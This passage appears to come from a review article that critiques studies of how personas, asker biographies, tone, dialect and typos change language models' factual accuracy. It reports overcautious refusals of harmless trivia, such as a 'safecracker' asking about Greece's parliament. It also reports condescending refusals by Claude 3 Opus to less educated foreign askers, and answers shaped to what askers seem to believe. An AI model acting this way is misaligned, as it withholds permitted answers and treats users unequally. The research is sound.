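| Model | Questions | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | TriviaQA | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
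| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 10.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Natural Questions | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% |

Ordinary text in front of a question is therefore associated with errors on known facts, but most of the effect doesn't depend on what the text says. An instruction to be truthful produced nearly as many errors as the persona and Alice-Bob prompts. The largest gap was 2.9 points (Mistral with personas, on Natural Questions), and in one case the personas produced slightly fewer errors. Llama, for example, correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first test, but said "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

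Part of the shared error rate probably comes from the drop from three worked examples to one. When Simhi and colleagues sorted facts into known and unknown with no examples, the results matched the usual method's only about 80% of the time. Other changes to the method made much less difference. A condition with one example and no added text would have shown how much the added text contributes. Strict grading doesn't seem to explain the errors, since the researchers checked a sample of forty and found that only one was actually a correct answer.

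The averages also hide differences between questions. When a model was tested with two kinds of prompt, only 29% to 47% of the questions it missed under either kind were missed under both. At 40% overlap, two kinds of prompt that each produce 100 errors would share about 57 of them, and the other 43 under each would be on different questions. The text before a question therefore affects which known facts a model gets wrong more than how many.

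Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the model still contained the "known" facts it got wrong. They shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports their method of separating known from unknown facts, though most errors remained in both groups. In further tests that included post-trained versions of the models, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts came with high confidence, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of confidence.

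### Roles for the one who answers

The professor in TruthfulQA and Bob in *HACK* are both roles assigned to the answerer, so on the mixture account they should matter more than a description of the asker. But the prompt that makes Bob the weaker student, lowers the standard and encourages guessing raises the error rate by only 2.7 points at most over the truthful prompts. That increase can't be attributed to his role alone, because the prompt also contains spelling mistakes and the advice about guessing.

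Developers often do the opposite and tell a model that it is an expert. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on this practice and reports that the improvements are inconsistent and that such roles can bring out stereotypes.

The largest test of roles, *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), had GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 write about 27,000 long encyclopedia articles from memory on ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. Each model wrote in three personas, one scientific and neutral, one left-leaning and one conservative. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, then broke the articles into claims and compared them with Wikipedia.

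The personas changed the wording in predictable ways. On Dutch colonization, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative ones, which used more words about development. On Babylon, the political differences were not significant. Factual precision was measured as the share of claims Wikipedia supports, out of those it either supports or contradicts. For the same model and topic, it never differed by more than 3.6 points between two personas. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes what an article says but not how often its claims are right.

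That conclusion is a little strong. Precision averaged between 94% and 99%, so a difference of 3.6 points could be a large change in the number of errors. At 95% precision, a fall of that size would raise the share of wrong claims from 5% to 8.6%, although the 3.6-point difference was the largest of 27 possible comparisons. Precision also leaves out claims that can't be confirmed or refuted from Wikipedia, and a persona might lead a model to make more of them.

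The personas were also a weak test of the mixture account. Left-leaning and conservative encyclopedia writers disagree more about emphasis than about dates and names, so the account predicts that these personas will change the vocabulary but have little effect on accuracy, as Saeed and Razniewski found. Accuracy did fall with the conspiracy theorist persona in TruthfulQA, which represents someone who disputes the facts in reference works.

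### Descriptions of the person asking

Akpinar and colleagues put a one-sentence description of the asker before questions with undisputed answers. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee chronobiologist asking where a pioneer of that field had studied. Others, such as an aspiring shipbroker, came at random from a large collection and had nothing to do with the question. In every condition, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. The table gives accuracy for TriviaQA and for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe.

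| Model | TriviaQA: no description | On-topic | Off-topic | PubMedQA: no description | On-topic | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6% | 85.5% | 60.0% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.5% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 78.5% | 81.4% | 78.4% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
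| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.1% | 90.1% | 88.3% | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

On trivia, an irrelevant description of the asker barely changed the accuracy of five of the six models, but Claude 3 Sonnet, the oldest Claude model tested, lost 28 points. Every model lost accuracy on the biomedical questions. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 18% on them, well below the roughly one-third expected from random guessing, so many of its replies must have contained no usable answer.

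The descriptions that suited the question raised accuracy on PubMedQA for five of the six models, significantly for three. They may have worked partly by giving away information, since the models could see the question when they wrote them. For the question about the chronobiologist's university, one description of an asker mentions German universities and another mentions mid-20th-century Germany.

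Akpinar and colleagues also varied the asker's character, but only with the three Claude models. A gullible asker cut Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on TriviaQA to 49%, and an asker who believed in conspiracies cut it to 42%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed above 91% with both. On SimpleQA, a set of hard short questions, however, its accuracy fell from 32% to 16% for a sceptical asker and 15% for a gullible one. It fell only to 30% for the conspiracy theorist. If the model were matching its answers to the asker's beliefs, the conspiracy theorist should have lowered its accuracy the most, although these questions contain little that a conspiracy theorist would dispute.

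A simple instruction in the system prompt helped in some cases. On SimpleQA, off-topic askers changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% of its original value without the instruction and by 0.3% with it. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the instruction reduced the change only from 89% to 58%.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used longer descriptions, placing a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question from TruthfulQA and from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They varied the supposed writer's education, English proficiency and country. One comparison used biographies of an American and an Iranian. For each person, the biographies differed only in education, with the same hobbies and nearly the same language. The table gives the share of correct answers over four runs.

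| Model | Questions | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
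| Llama 3-8B | TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 48.4% | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3-8B | SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

Claude 3 Opus did worse for the less educated askers and much worse for the Iranian one. GPT-4 showed no significant change here, though it lost two to three points on SciQ with other biographies of less educated people. With every biography in the table, including the educated American's, Llama 3 lost accuracy on SciQ and gained it on TruthfulQA. In another set of biographies, all three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for non-native speakers with poor English.

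Country alone had a smaller effect. With biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were almost equally accurate for Americans, Iranians and Chinese. Claude's accuracy on TruthfulQA ranged from 72% for an Iranian woman to 82% for a Chinese man.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but Llama 3's scores on SciQ suggest there was one. It scored 67% with the generated biography of an educated American and 89% to 90% with the real ones. These biographies all describe highly educated Americans, so something else in the text, perhaps its style or the list of hobbies, must account for the gap. The researchers' conclusion that all three models underperform for vulnerable users holds well for Claude 3 Opus but only in part for the other two.

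### Genre-following or adaptation to a person

A biography placed before a question could affect the answer as a sample of a kind of text, as in the mixture account, or as information about the asker. The kinds of errors in the answers help distinguish these two explanations.

Akpinar and colleagues assigned overlapping labels to 2,000 cases in which an off-topic description of the asker changed whether the model was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much of the labeling under one researcher's direction. In 868 cases the response claimed ignorance of something the model answered without the description. In 565 the model remarked that the question didn't match the asker, and in 206 it declined to answer for that reason. In 229 it withheld information because of the asker's presumed purpose. When an asker described as a safecracker asked which country's parliament is the Vouli, the model refused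 to help with illegal activities.

These are adjustments to a person, even if clumsy ones. A safecracker's text about Greece would still name Greece. The mixture account also predicts little change on undisputed trivia, but Claude 3 Sonnet lost 28 points there. The model's behavior was closer to what the mixture account describes in only 35 of the 2,000 cases, where it took the asker's identity for its own. For example, when an orthodontist asked about a river, it replied that its own knowledge was "focused on dentistry".

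Refusals also explain much of Claude 3 Opus's lower accuracy with less educated foreign askers. It refused to answer them 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt had no biography, an increase of about 7 points. For the five such askers whose scores Poole-Dayan and colleagues tabulate, its accuracy averaged about 11 points lower than with no biography. The comparison is rough because the refusal rate may cover additional biographies. Some refusals depended on the topic, such as nuclear power or anatomy when the asker was a less educated person from Iran or Russia.

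Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated askers to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% of its refusals to educated ones. Some were written in a caricature of broken English or rural dialect. In these replies Claude imitated the register it associated with the asker, but it refused to choose an answer rather than giving one that such a writer would typically believe.

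The rest of the losses are wrong answers, which are harder to interpret. Llama 3 refused less educated foreign askers no more often than it did when given no biography, so its drop on SciQ comes from mistakes. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated askers only on the questions that Lin and colleagues had selected because GPT-3 got them wrong. Errors concentrated on tempting misconceptions fit the mixture account, but they fit equally well with a model that tells people what they seem likely to believe, a tendency that Perez and colleagues had already reported for askers described as very uneducated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest that human raters may have rewarded agreeable answers in post-training.

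### A bare question has a register too

These comparisons usually use the question on its own as the baseline. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that this baseline is neutral. They had five recent models choose between pairs of countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The questions included which country has cooler people or a more interesting culture, so the experiment mostly measured preferences rather than factual accuracy.

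The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons. They used Llama-3.3-70B to compare this effect with ordinary noise. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%), paraphrasing the prompt in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the randomness of the output in 8 of 150 (5%). The model's task therefore mattered more than the wording of its instructions.

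With no task in the prompt, the models reasoned in a formal, essay-like register, closer to the school essay than to Reddit or the video blog, and hedged more than in any other context. All five also favoured richer countries more than their average across contexts. In a second experiment, on how the models value outcomes such as saving lives or receiving money, the bare question was the second most unusual context, after Reddit. GPT-3's null prompt and the conditions without a biography are likewise contexts of their own, so a drop in accuracy from them shows a difference between two kinds of text rather than a loss from a neutral baseline.

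Two of the traits, democracy and life expectancy, have a factual side. On life expectancy, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts, Llama-3.1-8B's and Mistral Small 4's in four each, and Qwen3-30B's in none. Choices on the two factual traits varied less overall than those on the four matters of taste. The average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries changed by 0.4 places across contexts on the factual traits and by 1.9 on the matters of taste. Trhlik and colleagues compared the models' choices across contexts but not with published statistics, so we can't tell which context made the models most accurate.

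In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues put identical factual questions into a quiz, a chat and a blog, but used only GPT-3. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik and colleagues used modern assistants and realistic genres, but asked mainly about tastes and values. A better experiment would give modern assistants the same factual questions in a forum thread, an exam, an academic query and a casual chat, which neither study did. It would have to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

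## Experiments that reword the question in another style

Rewording the question is a more realistic test than changing the text around it, because everyone words questions in their own way, while few people begin them with a biography or a mock quiz. However, rewording brings back the risk of losing information.

### One passage in 1,200 styles

Truong and colleagues started from 100 short descriptions of people, such as a tour guide in Minnesota and a factory worker who distrusts the COVID-19 vaccine. They paired each description with each of twelve attributes (three age groups, three levels of education, three native languages, and three categories of gender or sexual identity), which gave 1,200 imagined writers. A language model then played each writer and reworded the test passages. They told it to add nothing, keep the key information, and decline if it couldn't do both. They set no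 rules for slang or sentence length because they wanted the model to infer a style from the description.

Easy items may pass the answer check more often than hard ones, so dropping the items that failed could make the remaining test easier. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the original items into ten levels of difficulty and reweighted the results to match the original mix of levels.

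The researchers tested ten open models, from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to the 109-billion-parameter Llama-4-scout, on three benchmarks. CoQA asks short questions about a passage, CosmosQA asks what the people in a passage probably think or intend, and DS-1000 asks for Python code. The researchers report average gaps of 20, 11 and 28 "percentage points" between the best and worst groups of personas on these benchmarks. These are probably relative changes, because in their own example, Qwen-3-32b lost only 2 points on CoQA (0.14 to 0.12), 5 on CosmosQA (0.78 to 0.73) and 6 on DS-1000 (0.18 to 0.12).

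Comparing the top and bottom quarters of 1,200 personas ranked by score will show some gap even if style makes no difference. The effect is more likely to be real if the same personas do badly with different models. They did on CoQA, where the correlation between models was 0.84. The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 and only 0.07 on CosmosQA, so much of the gap on CosmosQA may be noise. Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Nine of them had not finished high school, and four were elderly. Rewrites in the worst-scoring styles had simpler sentences and more hedging than those in the best-scoring styles, which were more academic and technical.

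A bad rewrite would also lower every model's accuracy, so agreement between models doesn't prove that style is responsible. In the example Truong and colleagues print, the narrator's Chinese neighbour keeps bringing meals. The rewrite drops the name of the neighbour's daughter, changes Shanghai to China, and has the neighbour ask whether the narrator, rather than the food, was too salty. It also contains slips such as "holding he hand", although the researchers describe the rewrites as free of grammatical errors. When asked for the first phrase the narrator learns, a model answered "ni hao" (hello) instead of "thank you". That is wrong, but the passage mentions that the narrator could already say hello.

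The CoQA scores are also hard to interpret because they measure how similar the model's answer is to a short reference answer, with 1 as a perfect match. A score of 0.14 for a capable model suggests that the measure mostly reflects the form of the answer. CoQA also tests reading rather than recall, since the answers are in the passage. The experiment is decent evidence that simple, hesitant writing makes a passage or a coding problem somewhat harder for open models from 2024 and 2025. It provides little evidence about whether that style would change their answers to questions that depend on recalled facts, such as one about knuckles.

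### Casual queries and systems that search

*Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) tested how rewording factual questions affects systems that search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find. The questions came from PopQA and EntityQuestions, which contain tidy questions about named people and things, and from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which contain real search queries. For each kind of rewording, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 5,000 questions from each dataset to make them less formal, more polite or harder to read. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" When people checked 250 rewrites of all kinds, about 95% still had the same answer.

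In the search step, informal queries on MS MARCO caused the largest loss in recall, measured by whether the top five passages contained the answer. Recall fell by 40% for Contriever, from 0.25 to about 0.15, and by 16% for ModernBERT, the newer of the two search models tested, from 0.40 to about 0.34. The right passages were often still retrieved but ranked lower. With misspelled queries, for example, Contriever's recall fell by 22% in the top five passages but only 12% in the top hundred.

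The answer step used nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With passages from ModernBERT, informal queries lowered the average score by 7% to 19%, depending on the collection. Those scores measure whether the reply contains the reference answer word for word. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, Cao and colleagues also had another language model judge the answers by meaning. The table gives the relative drop in score from informal queries under both methods.

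| Collection | Loss when matching words | Loss when judging meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 10.7% | 11.8% |
| Natural Questions | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| MS MARCO | 20.7% | 4.1% |
| EntityQuestions | 5.8% | 5.1% |

On MS MARCO, where the effect looked largest, most of it came from the grading.

When the models answered questions from PopQA and Natural Questions without search, informal wording made hardly any difference. So when a casual query got a worse answer with search, it was usually because the search had found worse passages, not because the wording made the model itself less accurate.

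This is the most direct evidence on whether a casual register affects factual recall, and it suggests that it mostly doesn't, at least in these models. However, the prompts included worked examples in both the original and the reworded style, with the same answer, which may have taught the models to ignore the difference. The null result also doesn't count against the mixture account, because casual and formal writers don't disagree about facts like who wrote *Dolores Claiborne*. Testing that account would require questions that invite popular misconceptions.

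Casual wording wasn't unusually harmful to the search-based systems either. The harder-to-read rewrites, which were stiff and wordy, lowered scores by 15% to 18% on average, more than informal wording did on three of the four collections. One asked which individuals had leading roles in an "upcoming cinematic production". Unfamiliar wording explains both results better than the idea that informal style lowers scores by suggesting an unreliable writer, because if that were the cause, stiff formal prose shouldn't lower them more.

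### Clinical cases in a different voice

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 36 medical students (called "clinicians" in the paper) by asking both groups three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed tests or other resources. The models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama-3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The study did not define correct answers, so it measures whether treatment choices stay the same, not whether they are accurate.

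Gourabathina and colleagues tested the style changes on 100 cases, half about cancer patients and half from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Llama-3-8B rewrote each case with hedges such as "sort of" and "maybe", or with exclamations and words like "really". The researchers conclude that these changes, and changes to the patient's gender, affected the models more than they affected the students. They measured this by mutual information, which is how much knowing the decision on the original case helps predict the decision on the reworded one.

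Mutual information is low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. A model that recommends managing at home in 2% of cases, and gives the same answers after rewording, would score only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it in 40% of cases, and changes a tenth of all decisions equally in both directions, would score 0.51 bits. The model would look less stable even though it is perfectly consistent. Gourabathina and colleagues report that the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more resources, so the comparison can't show that style affected the models more than the students.

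For the format changes, the researchers used another 100 cases. Two copies of GPT-4 played a doctor and a patient in conversation, and GPT-4 then summarized the patient's replies. Here the students' choices changed more than the models' did. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often. But no student saw two versions of the same case, so some of the changes are differences between students, who agreed with each other only moderately. The conversation may also have left out details that the "doctor" never asked about.

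### Politeness

Yin and colleagues (2024) reported that very rude prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B, while GPT-4 showed no clear trend. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), which got much more attention, tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, set by a phrase added before each question. A very polite phrase was "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one was "Hey gofer, figure this out." Accuracy rose with each step toward rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts through 81.4%, 82.2% and 82.8% to 84.8% for very rude ones.

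On a 50-question test, a difference of four percentage points is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar found the difference highly significant because they ran the whole test ten times in each tone and compared the scores. Repeated runs can show that a gap isn't due to randomness in the model's output, but not that it would appear with other questions. If GPT-4o's output had no randomness, every run would produce the same two-question gap, so more runs would add no evidence about other questions.

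To draw conclusions about tone in general, we have to treat the questions as the sample. Suppose two questions change from wrong to right and none change the other way. If tone made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, so both would go the same way half the time (p = 0.5). Getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 would take six changes, all in the same direction (p = 0.03), which is a gap of 12 points on this test.

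Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*, reran the same 50 questions on GPT-4o in February 2026, again with ten runs per tone. Accuracy no longer rose steadily from very polite to very rude prompts. Very polite prompts scored 82.2%, very rude ones 82.6%, and neutral ones 80.4%, the lowest of the five tones. Very polite prompts did significantly better than neutral ones (p = 0.02), whereas in 2025 they had done significantly worse (p = 0.002). OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but even if it did, this reversal on the same questions means the test isn't measuring a stable effect of politeness.

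Another possible problem is that ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answer key. It seems to have done this well enough, since in the rerun GPT-5-nano agreed with the key more than 99% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at least 97%. But scores that high leave little room to detect an effect of tone in either model.

### A larger test of tone

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They used the very polite and very rude phrases from the earlier 2025 study. They also ran each prompt ten times, but they correctly averaged the runs for each question before comparing across questions.

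Of 54 comparisons (three models, six subjects, three pairs of tones), four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. All four were in philosophy or law. In three of them, very rude prompts scored 2 to 3 points lower than neutral ones, and in the fourth, very polite prompts scored 2 points lower.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the effects become negligible when they pool the subjects. Their pooled results suggest something slightly different. Over the three humanities subjects, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.1 points. Across the separate subjects and models, the politer prompt beat the very rude one in 27 of 36 comparisons and lost in five. So if rudeness has a general effect on these models, it is a small loss, the opposite of what the 50 questions seemed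 to show. (A few of the printed intervals aren't centred on their estimates, so the tables contain some mistakes, but not in the significant results for single subjects or in Llama's pooled one.)

### Flattery, threats and reasoning

In their 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar also used MMLU, with ten questions from each of its 57 subjects. They added two extreme tones, flattery and threats. One threat reads "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." This time, some effects were large. Threats cut GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2%, a net loss of about 63 questions. With flattery, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 10 percentage points lower than with no added phrase. Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in every run, so the researchers tested for significance across questions instead of runs, and the drop was still highly significant.

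Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, gave the same four models 570 MMLU questions, chosen in the same way. They wrote new phrases of similar length for all seven tones and told the models to reason step by step before answering. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for each model and the tone that produced each.

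| Model | May: lowest | May: highest | July: lowest | July: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% (threatening) | 81.3% (neutral) | 87.8% (neutral) | 89.0% (rude) |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2% (threatening) | 82.4% (neutral) | 86.2% (polite) | 87.0% (very rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) | 90.7% (threatening) | 87.7% (rude) | 90.1% (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (flattering) | 73.0% (polite) | 85.3% (rude) | 88.2% (neutral) |

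No model had the same best tone or the same worst tone in both experiments. GPT-5-nano's range shrank from 11 points to less than one, and Flash Lite's from 12 points to three. Reasoning before answering may have made the models less sensitive to tone, or the new phrases may have been less disruptive. The reasoning and the phrases changed at the same time, so we can't tell which explains the smaller ranges.

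In May, the researchers suggested that GPT-5-nano treats threats as possible policy violations and spends effort checking them, though they call this speculative. If they are right, some of the lost answers may have been refusals, like those that some askers in the last section received.

The July phrases also mix tone with instructions. The rude one includes an instruction not to "give any extra text", and the neutral one includes a request for a single letter. This matters most for the paper's main finding, that output length varied by up to 44% between tones. Flash Lite wrote about 1,200 tokens per answer after the neutral phrase and 2,200 after the polite one, but of these two, only the neutral phrase included a request for a short answer.

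In November 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* still led with the original result from the 50 questions, though it noted that most users can no longer get GPT-4o, the model tested.

Some studies of politeness don't measure accuracy. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and report that polite prompts improved quality by up to 11%. Their quality score averages eight properties of the text, including coherence, grammar, readability and lack of toxicity. None of the eight is factual accuracy, so a fluent but mistaken explanation of quantum entanglement could score well.

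### Formality in a drug-discovery assistant

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, tested how a question's formality affects ChatInvent, an AstraZeneca assistant that answers requests by calling chemistry software. They wrote 20 questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword each one at four levels, from very formal to very informal. They used 30 of the 100 questions, counting the originals, to adjust the model that graded the answers, and the other 70 for the test.

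After the researchers removed nine failed runs, the scores for relevance, clarity and staying within scope were at their maximum for every level of formality. Completeness varied between 0.67 and 0.77 (on a scale from 0 to 1) without any trend. With the failed runs included, the most formal questions had seemed to do worst. Five of the nine runs reached a limit on the number of steps (four of these were versions of the same question), and a content filter blocked the other four.

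Granqvist and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that formality matters. Their 9 to 15 questions per level support little more than that, since so small a sample could easily miss a moderate effect. Removing the blocked requests also assumes that the wording didn't affect what the filter blocked. The study is more useful for showing that a single faulty question, repeated in several styles, can produce what looks like an effect of style.

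### Dialect

The evidence is more consistent for dialect. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program that applies grammatical rules to turn standard American English into six other varieties. For example, "She is always studying" can become "She always be studying" in African American English. They reworded the questions but left the answers and any supporting text unchanged. They tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on three large sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google searches), SciQ and MMLU. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the varieties.

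| Variety | Model | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | Gemma-2B | −3.6 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| African American English | Mistral 7B | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| African American English | GPT-4o-mini | −1.9 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Singaporean English | Gemma-2B | −4.8 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Singaporean English | Mistral 7B | −5.6 | −1.9 | −2.8 |
| Singaporean English | GPT-4o-mini | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

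Pan and colleagues report a much larger headline figure, a reduction of up to 20%. It covers only questions that a model got right in standard English, where its score can only fall. Gemma-2B lost 21.6% of its correct MMLU answers when the questions were in Singaporean English, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 34.1%. About 850 right answers became wrong, and about as many wrong ones became right. Random guessing would score 25% on this test, so many of those answers were probably lucky guesses that any rewording would have changed.

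Their overall figures have a different flaw. Each variety's score covers only the questions that the rules changed, while the standard English score covers nearly all the questions. This hardly affects the two varieties in the table, because the rules changed almost every question, but for Chicano English they changed little more than half of the MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini seems to lose 6.1 points in Chicano English, its largest drop on MMLU, yet among the questions it had answered correctly in standard English, Chicano English reduced its accuracy the least.

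Three rules each accounted for at least 45% of the loss where they applied: using "it" for "there" (as in "it's a man at the door"), leaving out "is" or "are", and using "y'all". Singaporean English, which caused the largest loss overall, also produced the text that a separate language model predicted least well. Both findings fit the explanation that unfamiliar wording is harder to process. Neither suggests that the models were imitating what speakers of a dialect believe.

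*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reviews earlier work that found similar, consistent drops for five English dialects across 12 datasets. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that text written by speakers of African American English causes larger drops than text generated by rules, so their own figures may understate the drop.

### Typing errors

Cao and colleagues gave each word in a query a 20% chance of a random typing error. When ModernBERT was used for the search, the errors lowered answer scores by an average of 8% to 21%, depending on the collection. When answers were judged by meaning, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by 21% on PopQA and 10% on EntityQuestions, but by only 5% to 6% on the two collections of real search queries. Questions in PopQA and EntityQuestions depend on a name, and a misspelled name can lead the search to the wrong document.

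Translating queries into Afrikaans and back caused even larger losses, averaging 22% to 34%. But the translation can change what the question is about. In one printed example, the ship HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey". The people who checked the rewrites rejected a changed name only if more than two characters differed, so this one would have passed.

### Which effects hold up

The popular claim that rudeness improves accuracy has failed to replicate, both in a rerun of the same test and in a larger test with other models and questions. GPT-4o did not show the effect on the same 50 questions, and in the larger test accuracy tended to be lower with rude prompts.

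| Change in wording | Best evidence of an effect | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, hesitant style in a passage | Ten open models | Across models on CoQA, less so on DS-1000, hardly at all on CosmosQA |
| Informal query, with search | Two search models, nine open models | Yes, on all four collections, though grading by meaning shrinks it on two |
| Informal query, without search | Little effect in the same nine models | The null result has not had a test on common misconceptions |
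| Rude instead of polite | GPT-4o | No, and Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse with rudeness |
| Flattery or threats | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-5-nano | Not with new phrases and step-by-step reasoning |
| Dialect | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini | Yes, usually a loss of a few points |
| Typing errors, with search | Nine open models | Yes, on all four collections, most clearly where a name matters |

The best-supported effects occur when the wording makes a question harder to parse or a document harder to find. The large effects of tone came from small, cheap models, and the newest models in the tone and dialect tests date from 2025. These results give little reason to expect that tone alone would greatly change the accuracy of the strongest models of late 2026, but none of the experiments tested those models.

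## Experiments that place a claim in different kinds of documents

People also give language models documents to check, summarise or act on, and some of those documents contain false claims. On the mixture account, a model continuing a forum thread should write what forum users would write. When checking the thread, however, it should trust it less than a medical record. The experiments in this section mostly test whether models can adjust their trust to the kind of document.

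### False advice in hospital notes and forum posts

In a paper for The Lancet Digital Health, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice false medical claims. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, and several models trained for medicine. *Large language models and misinformation*, The Lancet's commentary on the paper, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

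The false claims came in three kinds of text:

- Hospital discharge notes were real records, to each of which two physicians added one false recommendation.
- Forum posts were 140 pieces of health misinformation that physicians picked from more than 760 real posts.
- Vignettes were 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and checked.

The basic prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the Reddit posts. The rate for the vignettes was also low, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the paper. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of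 texts in the test. If the models accepted claims in vignettes about as rarely as in Reddit posts, discharge notes must have made up about 60% of the material to produce an average of 32%.

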